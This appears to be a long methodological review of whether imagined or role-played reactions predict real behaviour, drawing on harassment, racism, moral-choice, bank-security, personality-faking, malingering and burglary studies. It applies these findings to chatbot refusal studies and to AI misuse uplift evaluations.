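| Response to the harassing questions | Imagined | Real |
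|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Asked why he wanted to know, or objected politely | 62% | 40% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Most of the women who asked the interviewer why he wanted to know waited until the end, when he invited questions, so fewer than 40% challenged him on the spot.

The two groups were not strictly comparable, because the women who imagined the interview were about three years younger on average and had not applied for a job. The age gap seems unlikely to explain the difference between 68% and zero. The job is a more likely explanation, because a woman who walked out of the real interview would have lost her chance of getting it.

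The researchers also measured emotion differently in the two groups. The applicants rated their mood on a list of words, which may have prompted some to report fear they would not otherwise have mentioned. But the list also included "angry", and fewer applicants reported anger than women who imagined the interview. Those women therefore seem to have predicted the wrong emotion, not just the wrong amount.

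Women who only imagined the interview also seem to have misjudged how emotion affects behaviour. Those who imagined being angry were somewhat more likely to imagine confronting the interviewer (a correlation of 0.23). In the real interviews, anger had almost no relation to confrontation (0.05), while frightened women confronted him less (−0.40). The real-interview figures come from only 25 women, so they are rough.

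People can be just as wrong about how they would react to something they witness. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by the psychologist Kerry Kawakami with 120 non-black volunteers. Half sat in a room with a black actor and a white actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used an extreme racial slur. These volunteers then reported their mood and chose one of the actors as a partner for a word task. The other half only heard about the events and predicted how they would react.

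These forecasters expected to be very upset by either comment, but volunteers who heard one were no more distressed than those who heard neither. Only 10–20% of the forecasters said they would choose the white actor as a partner, but 63% of the volunteers in the room did. Kawakami told York University that people's responses were "much more muted" than they expected.

Part of the gap between forecasters and volunteers could be a demand effect and not a mistake about feelings, because the forecasters may not have wanted to look racist in front of the researchers. Yong argues that this pressure cannot explain the gap, since the volunteers in the room had the same reason to look good. But the pressure may have been stronger for the forecasters. To someone who hears a short description with a racist remark in it, the remark is obviously the point of the study, while a volunteer waiting for a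 word task may not connect the remark with the choice of partner.

Kawakami showed another group a more vivid version, a video of the scene filmed from where the volunteer would sit, but they still expected to be more upset than people really were. Refusal studies could easily replace a written exchange with a realistic chat window, but this result suggests that the change may not make participants' predictions more accurate. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed later research on racism and sexism and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

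### Choices that harm others

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues tested whether people would give up money to protect someone else from pain. Twenty participants each received £20 and made 20 decisions. In each, they could spend up to £1 to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to another person, and they then watched the result on video. The researchers told them they could keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number up to ten. The other person was an actor, and the videos were prerecorded.

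Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said how much of the money they would keep. Their average answer was £1.53, while those who made the choice for real kept an average of £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, but every participant in the real version kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

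The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from the format, because the two groups answered different questions. The readers chose between keeping the £20 and spending it to stop all the shocks. If two of the 26 had kept everything and the rest nothing, the average would have been £1.54 with a standard deviation of 5.43, almost exactly the published figures. The participants in the real version could compromise 20 times, for example by paying 50p for a weaker shock, so someone who would never keep the whole £20 might still keep some of it.

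The written version left out a great deal, so in a second study the researchers gradually added information about the situation, and the hypothetical answers moved closer to real behaviour. This seems to conflict with the failure of Kawakami's video. A possible explanation is that FeldmanHall and colleagues made the personal gain more noticeable, whereas the video mainly made the offence more vivid. If so, a vignette predicts behaviour better when it conveys what the person stands to gain or lose, and realism alone does little. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* also found that how realistic participants considered a dilemma did not predict their answers.

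Self-interest cannot explain every difference between imagined and real choices. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a real version of the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to harm one individual to save five. Participants were told that five mice would receive an electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. About 84% of those who faced the cages pressed the button, while about 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would.

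Participants' answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how they felt about the decision, including their doubt and discomfort. The standard dilemmas concern human deaths, so they may have failed to predict the choice partly because people reason differently about mice. That difference cannot explain the 18-point gap between the real and imagined versions of the mouse problem, because both versions involved mice.

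Real involvement can even reverse the difference between two conditions. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), participants judged whether someone should press a button in a game show. When the researchers staged the game, more participants approved if the button targeted a player than if it targeted a member of the audience. When participants had only read about the game, more had approved if it targeted a member of the audience. The researchers suggest that being in a situation produces a "hot" emotional state, and that people in a "cold" state predict its effects badly.

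### Which answers carry over

Imagined reactions can match real ones. Robinson and Clore (2001) showed emotional pictures to one group and gave another group written descriptions of the same pictures. The two groups largely agreed in their *appraisals*, or judgments of what a picture meant for them, such as whether it was pleasant or threatening. They also agreed on which appraisals went with which emotions. However, this was an easy test for imagination, because someone looking at a picture does not have to act and has little to lose.

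Early role-playing experiments support the same conclusion. Geller describes a 1974 experiment by Holmes and Bennett in which role players could imitate anxious people's self-reports but not their bodily reactions. In a role-played version of Milgram's study by O'Leary and colleagues, participants who rated the shocks as if they were real gave almost the same pain ratings as Milgram's deceived participants. When they answered as themselves, their ratings were close to zero. People evidently know that a strong shock hurts and can report this without feeling anything, so a correct answer on a questionnaire is no evidence that the participant felt the emotion.

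Judgments made on paper are accurate enough for some purposes. Before the job interviews, Woodzicka and LaFrance asked 39 women to rate possible questions on paper, and used the ratings to choose harassing questions and equally surprising harmless ones. The applicants who heard the harassing questions were more afraid than those who heard the harmless ones. Women reading the questions could tell which would be worse to hear, even though women imagining the whole interview did not foresee the fear.

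People mispredict the difference between two situations more often when the difference they expect reflects a social norm. Kawakami's forecasters were sure hearing a slur would be worse than hearing nothing, but the volunteers reported no more distress when they heard one. Most people think a slur ought to upset whoever hears it, and the forecasters may have reported that belief. Role players who know hacking is wrong may likewise report what they think a hacker ought to feel.

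Predictions of how strongly people will feel are less reliable, and predictions of what they will do are even less so. In the interviews and in Kawakami's experiment, people predicted firm action, but few took it when it risked their job or caused some awkwardness. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people predicted they would be more generous than they were with real money. The errors were large and mostly made participants look better than they were.

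### What this means for rated frustration

To rate their frustration, participants have to judge whether the reply was unhelpful or rude, and then say how much this bothers them. The first judgment probably carries over to real users fairly well. Anyone can see that a bare refusal gives the user less than partial compliance does, so the large difference Zheng and colleagues found between the two is probably in the right direction. Their scores for redirection and refusal with reasons differed by only 0.04 points, and nothing in the psychology experiments suggests that people imagine their reactions accurately enough to rank these two.

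The intensity of the rating is less trustworthy, and it could be too high or too low. In the experiments on harassment and racism, people seemed to overstate how upset or angry they would be. But those participants imagined the offence, whereas participants in a refusal study are really refused and imagine only their need for the answer. Someone who doesn't need the answer loses nothing when the chatbot withholds it, which should make the rating too low. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would therefore not correct the error.

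People who really need the information may also feel something other than frustration. The job applicants were more often afraid than angry, and hardly any of the women who imagined the interview had predicted fear. A user seeking help in a crisis might feel ashamed after a refusal, and a fraudster might worry that the company had noticed them. A study that measures only frustration would miss both reactions.

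Ratings of future use are the least trustworthy, because they predict the participant's own behaviour. Of the women who imagined the interview, 16% said they would walk out, but none of the applicants did. Real users may likewise keep using the chatbot after a bare refusal because it is useful for other things, or they may rephrase the request until it works. Developers have to observe users to find out which of these happens.

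Malicious motives add a difficulty that most of these experiments avoided. The women imagining an interview and the men giving fake shocks pictured themselves in a new situation, but a participant who plays an identity thief has to imagine being someone with different wants. The sociologist Walter Coutu called this *role taking* in 1951 and distinguished it from role playing. The results of FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that it will be hard. Almost nobody reading about the £20 said they would let a stranger suffer for it, so such readers may also underestimate how much a person who has decided to harm someone for money wants to succeed.

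## Security studies that compare role players with people at real risk

Security researchers can't ethically steal from participants to see whether they protect their passwords during an attack. Instead, they often give participants an invented account and ask them to imagine that it is theirs. These studies may make people look more careless than they are, because participants lose nothing if someone steals the password. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this by comparing people who played a bank customer with people who logged in to their own bank accounts.

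### An experiment with real bank accounts

The researchers used flyers around Harvard University to recruit 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, and paid them $25 each. Nineteen of them played a doctor doing his banking, using a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor but also read that he had chosen the bank for its security and wanted to protect his password. The other 28 used their own accounts.

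Each participant sat alone at a laptop and completed five small tasks, such as reporting whether the number of pennies in the account balance was odd or even. During the last three tasks, they saw increasingly obvious signs of an attack:

- The browser no longer showed "https" or the lock icon, which indicate an encrypted connection.
- A maintenance notice replaced the picture that each customer had chosen, and that the bank displays to prove its site is genuine.
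- A full-page browser warning recommended closing the site.

Software on the laptop produced these signs while keeping the connection to the bank secure. It recorded whether participants entered a password, but not the password itself. The table shows how many participants entered a password despite each sign.

| Sign of attack | Role | Role with security motive | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "https" or lock icon | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
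| Picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Warning page | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Schechter and colleagues scored participants by how many signs they ignored before first withholding their password. Role players, with their two groups combined, ignored more signs than people using their own accounts (P = 0.037). If role-playing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 3.7% of the time.

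The group with the plain role did not differ significantly from the own-account group when the researchers compared only those two (P = 0.184), but it did not differ significantly from the other role players either (P = 0.489). The experiment had too few participants to show whether a plain role is safe to use.

The size of the effect is just as uncertain. At the warning page, 63% of all role players entered their password, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 52 percentage points.

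### People missing from the results

The researchers could establish a full set of responses for only 57 of the 67 participants. At the warning page, they left out three people from the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords, because the software had recorded no password. If these three did not enter their passwords, 8 of 25 people in the group did (32%), and the gap with the role players grows to 31 points. If all three did, the figure is 11 of 25 (44%), the gap shrinks to 19 points, and the same statistical test gives a P-value of about 0.10, so the statistical significance of the main result depends on how these three people are counted.

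Another problem probably made the gap look smaller than it was. A few role players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, and the researchers still counted them as role players. These people had their own money at stake, so they may have been more careful than the rest of their group.

A further 21 volunteers never entered the study. Three refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and five could not remember their login details. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, Andrew Patrick (2007) suspected that some of the five were also worried about privacy and used forgetting as an excuse. If so, the study lost up to eight of its most cautious volunteers.

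In Marginal Guesswork's *Not The Emperor's New Security Studies* (2007), a colleague of Dhamija's replied that only three of 88 prospective participants had cited privacy, and that people often forget passwords. He added that someone who doesn't want researchers to see their bank details may still not notice a missing picture.

The comparison between groups depends more on whether all three lost the same kind of people. The role players received their login details on a sheet of paper, so presumably only people using their own accounts could drop out by forgetting their details. If Patrick is right about the excuses, the own-account group lost cautious people whom the other groups kept, and the true effect of role-playing is larger than the measured one.

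### Pressure to carry on

Patrick also argued that participants in every group were under pressure to log in. The flyers had invited people to help improve online banking, which they could hardly do if they refused to bank online. People in experiments also concentrate on finishing their tasks and tend to obey researchers, as they did in Milgram's experiments. The apparent danger rose in small steps, and people may accept a gradually growing risk that they would refuse if it came all at once. Patrick concluded that real customers ignore such signs of danger less often than these participants did.

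The argument about obedience is weaker than the others. Patrick assumed that an experimenter was probably in the room, but Schechter and colleagues report that participants were alone and that nobody else could see the details on their screens. Milgram found far less obedience when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. But the wish to finish the task doesn't depend on anyone watching, so that part of the objection still applies.

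Schechter and colleagues accept that participants may have been more willing to log in because they felt safe in a university building or obliged to earn their $25. They also mention reasons participants may have been less willing than real customers. Participants may have guessed that the study was about security and become more careful, and a real customer with a bill to pay has a stronger reason to log in than someone doing a task for a researcher.

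If these pressures affected all groups equally, the gap between the groups is still correct, but none of the percentages describes ordinary banking, because even the people using their own accounts knew they were in a study. If Patrick is right that the net pressure was to carry on, role players differ even more from real customers than from the own-account group.

Patrick proposed hiding the study's purpose better, for example by asking people to prepare an investment plan that requires them to look up their bank balance. Each person would log in only once, and anyone unwilling to log in would be counted in the results rather than treated as a dropout. Researchers studying refusals could similarly give people a larger task and have the chatbot refuse one request partway through.

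### Comparing one safeguard with another

Schechter and colleagues still thought role-playing could be useful for comparing security mechanisms, if every group plays the same role and only the mechanism differs. The comparison is valid as long as the role changes behaviour about equally under each mechanism.

Their own results suggest that it may not. Among people using their own accounts, the share who entered a password fell 56 points, from 92% when the picture was missing to 36% at the warning page. Among role players it fell 37 points, from 100% to 63%, only about two-thirds as much. Geller's role-played obedience experiment had a similar result, with its three versions in the same order as Milgram's but with smaller differences between them.

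This is only a rough test because everyone saw the signs in the same order. People at the warning page had already met two other signs of an attack, and Schechter and colleagues warn against comparing the signs for this reason. The results still show why the effect of a role can vary. Everyone missed or ignored the absent lock icon, so having real money at stake could make no difference there, since it could matter only once people noticed that something was wrong.

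### "I would have been more careful in real life"

Participants often say they took risks because the setting was artificial. In a study of browser warnings by LERSSE, a computer security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, what participants did in the laboratory differed greatly from what they said they would do in everyday life. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011) reports that participants attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered.

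Participants who ignored a security warning and said they normally wouldn't may have been right, but their claim is also a prediction about an imagined situation. The women who imagined a sexist job interview likewise expected to act more firmly than the real applicants did. A person who has just ignored a warning in front of a researcher also has another reason to say they normally wouldn't.

Researchers have tested whether programmers who neglect security in a study would take more care in real work. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to write code that stored users' passwords. Of the 20 students who received instructions about security, 14 attempted a secure solution, compared with only 2 of the 20 who received none. When asked why they had left security out, students often said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been writing the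 code for a company.

Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) therefore set up a front company and hired freelance programmers for what looked like an ordinary job. *A Password-Storage Field Study with Freelance Developers* reports that the freelancers, like the students, did not store passwords securely unless someone told them to. Believing that the job was real was not enough to make them careful. This does not prove that the students were wrong about themselves, because the freelancers were different people.

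Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the freelance study without the deception, telling applicants that they would be taking part in research. Five of the 21 freelancers who received no instruction about security stored the passwords securely, compared with 15 of the 22 who received one. The researchers concluded that the deception in the earlier study had not made a large difference.

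A moderate difference is still possible. With 21 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who store passwords securely without being told to runs from about 11% to 45%. The two studies also recruited differently. The researchers selected freelancers for the disguised job, while freelancers applied for the announced one.

The result is also weak evidence about assigned intentions, because these freelancers did not play a role. They were programmers doing paid work, and had the same reason to do it whether the client was a company or a university. In both studies, any harm from bad code would have fallen on somebody else. The bank experiment changed whose money was at risk, which seems to matter more than whether people know they are in a study.

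### Passwords made for research

Researchers can also compare pretended and real behaviour when people choose passwords. Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, point out that most earlier research had used passwords created for a study or for accounts of little value. They obtained indirect access to the real passwords of more than 25,000 staff and students at one university. These passwords resembled those from research studies with similar rules more consistently than those leaked from low-value accounts.

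This is one of the better results for artificial tasks, probably because people have habits for inventing passwords and use them for any account, real or not. They can follow these habits without feeling any danger. To decide whether to obey a warning, however, they have to weigh the danger against their wish to continue.

### How often security studies simulate risk

*A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation* (Distler, Fassl and colleagues, 2021) analysed 284 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2018. Most experiments used simulated risk, meaning that participants imagined themselves in a dangerous scenario or researchers deceived them into thinking that a danger was real. Descriptive studies mostly relied on risks that people already faced. Few studies used deception, so most of the simulated risk must have come from scenarios,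 prototypes and assigned tasks.

Deceiving participants produces more realistic behaviour but can upset them. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent university students fraudulent emails without their consent. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. Many of the students felt angry and violated when they found out.

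Distler and colleagues also warn that a laboratory can lead people to say they care more about security than they otherwise would. In the bank experiment, playing a role made people act less carefully. An artificial setting can therefore push what people say and what they do in opposite directions, so researchers cannot assume that an error measured in one applies to the other. This matters for studies of refusals, which mostly collect what people say.

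### Telling people what to do and what to want

The extra paragraph in the bank experiment assigned participants a motive, much as a sentence telling them they are trying to hack a company does. It had no detectable effect, and a larger share of the group given the motive actually entered a password at the warning page than of the group without it. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the paragraph was too subtle, or that a longer description of the role made it more obvious that the account belonged to someone else.

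Other researchers have had mixed results with similar prompts. Fahl and colleagues compared the passwords students made while pretending to join a new university with the same students' real passwords. Distler and colleagues note that this study also found no effect of drawing attention to security. The programmers, however, responded strongly when the researchers told them to store passwords securely.

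The programmers' instruction was part of the job, so they could follow it without caring about security, as they would an instruction about page layout. Participants who read the paragraph about the doctor learned what he wanted but had to work out for themselves what to do about it. These studies are too small and too different from each other to be conclusive, but they suggest that researchers can more reliably get participants to carry out a task than to take on a desire.

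### Guarding money and causing harm

The invented doctor's motive should have been easy to adopt, because every participant was a customer of the same bank and presumably wanted to keep their own password safe. Most participants would have no similar motive of their own to draw on when playing an identity thief.

The lack of real stakes also affects the two kinds of role differently. Participants playing the doctor had no money to lose but still wanted to finish the tasks, so they were less cautious than real customers. A participant playing a hacker has no use for the information that the chatbot withholds, and so may be less persistent than a real hacker and less annoyed by a refusal. A developer therefore cannot use the gap between role players and real customers in the bank experiment to correct ratings from a refusal study.

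In *Empirical Research Methods in Usable Privacy and Security* (2023), Distler and colleagues note that participants may see protective behaviour as socially desirable and adapt their answers and actions to match. In a protective role, this may make people more careful, which would partly offset the lack of real risk. In a harmful role, participants don't need the information and may also be reluctant to seem eager for it. Both make the intention look weaker than it would be in someone who really held it, unless participants exaggerate the part.

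Researchers can compare people playing a protective role with people at real risk, because almost everyone has a password or some money to protect. The bank experiment needed only ordinary customers with their own accounts. An equivalent test of a harmful role would need people who have committed the offence or intend to.

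## Volunteers standing in for offenders, fakers and attackers

In a few settings, researchers can make known-groups comparisons because they can find people who really hold the intention. Job applicants have a reason to lie on a personality test, some people who claim compensation exaggerate their symptoms, and prisons hold experienced burglars.

To study lying, for example, a researcher gives the same test to people told to lie, people with a real reason to lie and people with no such reason. The researcher then compares the average scores of the first two groups with that of the third. Psychologists usually report each difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the lower-scoring group.

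Dividing the real group's shift by the instructed group's shift shows how much of the role-played effect occurs in real life. This is the closest existing test of how well an assigned bad intention matches a real one, but it is only as reliable as the researcher's method of deciding who belongs in the real group.

### Instructed fakers and job applicants

*Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates* (Viswesvaran and Ones, 1999) combined experiments in which some participants answered a personality test honestly and others were told to make the best possible impression. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared real job applicants with people not applying for a job. The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the instructed fakers and the applicants scored than their comparison groups.

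| Trait | Told to fake | Real applicants | Applicants' shift as a share of the instructed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.11 | 17% |
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.13 | 20% |

Averaged over the four traits, applicants' scores shifted by 0.28 and instructed fakers' by 0.63, so the real shift was 45% of the role-played one. Rosse cites a 1995 meta-analysis that put the instructed shift lower, at nearly half a standard deviation, which would raise the ratio to nearly 60%.

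The instructed fakers and the applicants both raised their scores on all four traits. The fakers raised each score by about the same amount, while applicants raised emotional stability and conscientiousness nearly four times as much as extraversion and openness. Birkeland and colleagues found that the ranking of these increases changed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants distort the traits they think the job requires. Someone told only to look good has less reason to favour particular traits.

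On average, the instructed group shifted more than real applicants did, whereas weak role adoption would have made it shift less. This is probably because participants, like the programmers told to store passwords securely, can follow an instruction to look good without having a real applicant's motive for doing so. They also risk nothing, whereas an applicant who claims to be perfect may arouse suspicion.

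The averages for real applicants include people who answered honestly, so they do not show that individual fakers lied less than people told to fake. Griffith and colleagues (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, contacted people who had applied for a job and asked them to retake the same personality test honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when they applied, depending on how strict the criterion was. If 40% of applicants fake and the rest answer honestly, an average shift of 0.45 in conscientiousness means that the fakers shifted by an average of 0.45 / 0.4 = 1.1, almost twice as much as people told to fake. The figure is 0.9 if 50% fake and 1.5 if 30% do.

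This calculation is rough because it combines results from different studies and treats everyone below the cut-off as honest. Job applicants may also really be more conscientious than other people. But it shows how a real group can have a smaller average shift than role players and still include people who shift much further. Role players are all given the same intention, while applicants decide for themselves whether to fake and by how much.

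Refusal studies have the same limitation. When every participant is told that they are trying to hack a company, the result is an average across people with the same assigned goal. Real users who ask about network defences with bad intentions probably range from the idly curious to the determined, and that average is little help in predicting the judgments of either group.

Testing the same people twice, once as job applicants and once with no job at stake, avoids comparing applicants with people who may differ from them in other ways. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 such studies and found moderately higher scores when a job was at stake. The difference was larger in studies where the high-stakes test came first. Griffith and colleagues tested people in that order, so their estimate may be too high.

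The gap between instructed and real faking also appears with tests designed to be hard to fake. A forced-choice test asks people to pick between statements that are meant to be equally flattering, so they can't agree with every flattering one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (2021) reports larger score shifts in experiments than among real applicants, and larger shifts among applicants than among people already in the job, with two exceptions in 20 comparisons. The only notable shift among applicants was 0.35, for conscientiousness.

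Role players are a better guide to whether faking damages a test than to how much real applicants inflate their scores, which they can't reliably show. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues examined 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. The motivated samples were made up of either people told to fake or real applicants. Faking weakened the correlation between the test and the outcome it was meant to predict by 0.05 to 0.08, leaving 64% to 72% of its original strength. The correlation fell in both kinds of motivated sample, so a researcher who only wanted to know whether faking does harm could have relied on volunteers.

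### People who feign illness

Malingering means inventing or exaggerating an illness for outside gain, such as compensation or a lighter sentence. Psychologists who design tests to detect it usually ask healthy volunteers to pretend to be ill, because malingerers don't come forward. In 1983, Richard Rogers and James Cavanaugh described the paradox of using volunteers who fake because they were asked to in order to study people who fake when asked to be honest.

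To check whether the volunteers behave like real malingerers, researchers need to identify real malingerers, who rarely confess. Some memory tests partly solve this problem. The examiner shows 50 pictures and then asks, for each one, which of two pictures the person saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 18 or lower only about 3% of the time. A person who scores that low probably knew the right answers and avoided them.

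This method finds only the clumsiest malingerers. A careful one would get a believable number of questions wrong and end up in the honest group. So even if role players resemble the malingerers who were caught, they may differ from those who went undetected.

Other studies classify people with an interview or a second test, which introduces a different error. Let *D* be the true difference in average scores between malingerers and honest patients. If a share *c* of the suspected malingerers are really ill, and a share *e* of the supposedly honest patients are malingering, the observed difference is (1 − *c* − *e*)*D*. With *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, it is only 70% of the true difference. Volunteers told to feign illness are not misclassified in this way, so they may appear to exaggerate more than real malingerers even if their scores are the same.

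Misclassification can't explain every failure of volunteers to represent malingerers. Rogers and colleagues developed a formula for detecting feigned mental illness from a personality questionnaire, using answers from real patients and from students told to feign. In 1998 they applied it to people in a forensic setting whom a structured interview had classified as malingering. The formula did poorly, and they cautioned against using it in that setting. It presumably reflected how students imagine mental illness, which may differ from what a defendant with months in custody would copy from the people around him.

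A crowdworker playing a hacker is in a similar position to those students. They may know about hackers mostly from films and news stories, and their answers may reflect that stereotype.

### Burglars and students

Burglary is easier to study because researchers can recruit people convicted of it and stage mock burglaries. In a small study, Nee and colleagues (2015) asked former burglars and students to burgle a real house and a computer-simulated one. In both, the former burglars spent more time than the students in areas with valuable contents, took more systematic routes, and stole fewer but more valuable items.

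In a larger study, Nee and colleagues (2019) sent 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people with no criminal record through a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars again behaved differently from both other groups. Their difference from the other offenders suggests that experience of burglary, rather than a general willingness to break the law, explains their behaviour.

The burglars were role-playing too, since nobody could arrest them and they couldn't keep what they took. Because nobody faced real stakes, these studies mainly show the effect of using different people. Assigning people an intention doesn't give them the knowledge that comes from experience, so a student told to steal doesn't know where to look, even if they try as hard as a burglar.

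That knowledge may also affect how people react to a refusal. Unlike a crowdworker, an experienced fraudster can tell which information is hard to get and which takes a minute to find, and will be annoyed only when a chatbot withholds the hard-to-get information.

Many criminologists skip the simulation and ask students to read a vignette about, say, driving home drunk and estimate how likely they would be to do it. Pogarsky (2004) found that students who considered themselves likelier to drive drunk were also more likely to cheat on a quiz when he gave them the chance. This supports using the estimates to rank people by their willingness to break rules, but it doesn't show that someone who reports a 30% chance of drunk driving would do so 30% of the time. Cheating on a quiz is also a much less serious offence than drunk driving.

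The questions can also change the answers. Bouffard, Exum and Collins (2010) gave some students a list of possible consequences of an offence and asked others to write their own. Students given the list readily endorsed consequences that the others seldom mentioned. Zheng and colleagues asked all participants to rate their frustration with a chatbot's reply, so some may have rated a feeling they would not have mentioned unprompted.

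### How uplift studies choose their stand-ins

Human uplift studies face the most extreme version of this recruiting problem. They help AI companies and governments judge how dangerous a system would be in an attacker's hands, but no attacker will take part. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them. Seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed examined worst-case misuse. The interviewees explained that they have to recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motivations, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

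No known-groups comparison measures the effect of using volunteers in place of attackers. Psychologists studying faking can at least test real job applicants, but researchers studying attacks can't give terrorists the same task as their volunteers. They have to decide in advance which characteristics of an attacker matter and look for volunteers who share them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists some problems with using volunteers to stand in for attackers. Its reporting standard covers only automated tests, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Limiting a study to people with a security clearance may bring in expertise that many attackers lack, and participants from one organisation may know each other and share answers. The appendix recommends recording participants' education, relevant background and experience with AI, and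 stating what a label such as "novice" meant in practice.

Some researchers also try to give volunteers an attacker's point of view. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran with the company Nemesys Insights. They invited more than 7,000 people and obtained usable plans from 527 participants with limited training in the relevant science. Each participant read a profile of about a page covering an imaginary attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, and then wrote a plan in the first person. The sessions lasted up to six hours, and facilitators checked on progress.

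This role description is much longer and more detailed than the single sentence in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. But the paper that used it describes no check on how far participants adopted the attacker's point of view, so it gives no evidence that the extra page made them try harder or plan differently.

Weak role adoption may not matter much for the study's main comparison. Participants with and without AI wrote plans for the same imaginary attackers, and if weak role adoption lowered the quality of both sets of plans equally, the effect cancels out when the two sets are compared. Gupta and colleagues also took experts' estimates of the AI-assisted plans' chances of success and compared them with the success rates of known past plots. The effect would not cancel out there, because that comparison depends on the absolute quality of the plans. If the volunteers cared less than real attackers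 would, the comparison would understate how dangerous AI-assisted plans are.

The researchers did correct for one difference. They told the expert graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months to prepare, and asked them not to penalise a brief plan if its author could clearly have added detail with more time. Graders can make that allowance based on what the plan contains, but they would find it much harder to judge what a more determined author would have thought of.

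### Persistence

The Los Alamos pilot study, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, shows that a result can depend on whether people try again after failing. Ten Los Alamos employees with no relevant experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Five had only internet access, and five also had ChatGPT o1, an AI model now several generations old. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished. After everyone who had failed tried again, the totals were three and four, so the gap shrank from two people to one.

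Even the first result is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, and gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. This help, which an attacker working alone would not have, kept people going who might otherwise have given up.

More attempts don't always narrow the gap. Suppose each attempt at a difficult task succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it, and attempts are independent. After *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ᵏ without AI and 1 − 0.97ᵏ with it, so the gap widens at first. The probabilities are invented, but the same happens for any task where success is unlikely on a single attempt.

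| Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 39 points |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |

If volunteers stopped after one attempt, the AI would appear to make little difference, but it doubles the chance of success for an attacker who makes 50 attempts. For an attacker who makes 300, it again barely changes the chance of success, though it saves a great deal of time. A study with unusually impatient volunteers can therefore underestimate or overestimate the uplift, depending on how hard the task is and how determined the attacker is.

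The pilot paper suggests a rule of thumb for sample size that accounts for persistence. The group with AI should contain about 1/p people, where p is the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time, that means at least 100 people. Such an attacker would make 100 attempts on average if all of them failed, so the rule in effect replaces one person's repeated attempts with single attempts by many people.

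One hundred volunteers trying once each are an imperfect substitute for one attacker trying 100 times. The attacker learns from each failure, which the volunteers can't do. On the other hand, an attacker who lacks a necessary skill may fail every time, while a varied group of 100 people probably includes a few who have it. Even if each volunteer had a 1% chance of success, a study of 100 would have no successes 37% of the time.

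### Paying for motivation

The same authors warn that paying participants, as they propose, may attract people who mainly want the money and approach the task differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones as well as an hourly rate, because incentives may greatly affect performance.

A bonus gives participants a real stake in succeeding, which most refusal studies lack, but they want the money rather than the attacker's goal. Someone working for a bonus will stop when it no longer justifies the remaining effort, while a person driven by a grievance may keep going. A bonus is therefore a good way to reproduce an attacker's effort over a few hours, but probably not an obsession that lasts years.

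Bonuses can also distort the comparison between groups. People in the control group, who are meant to work without AI, can often use a chatbot secretly at home, and a bonus gives them a reason to. Paskov and colleagues point out this trade-off, and one of their interviewees expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Cheating by the control group shrinks the measured uplift, so a bonus meant to make the study more realistic could make the AI look safer than it is.

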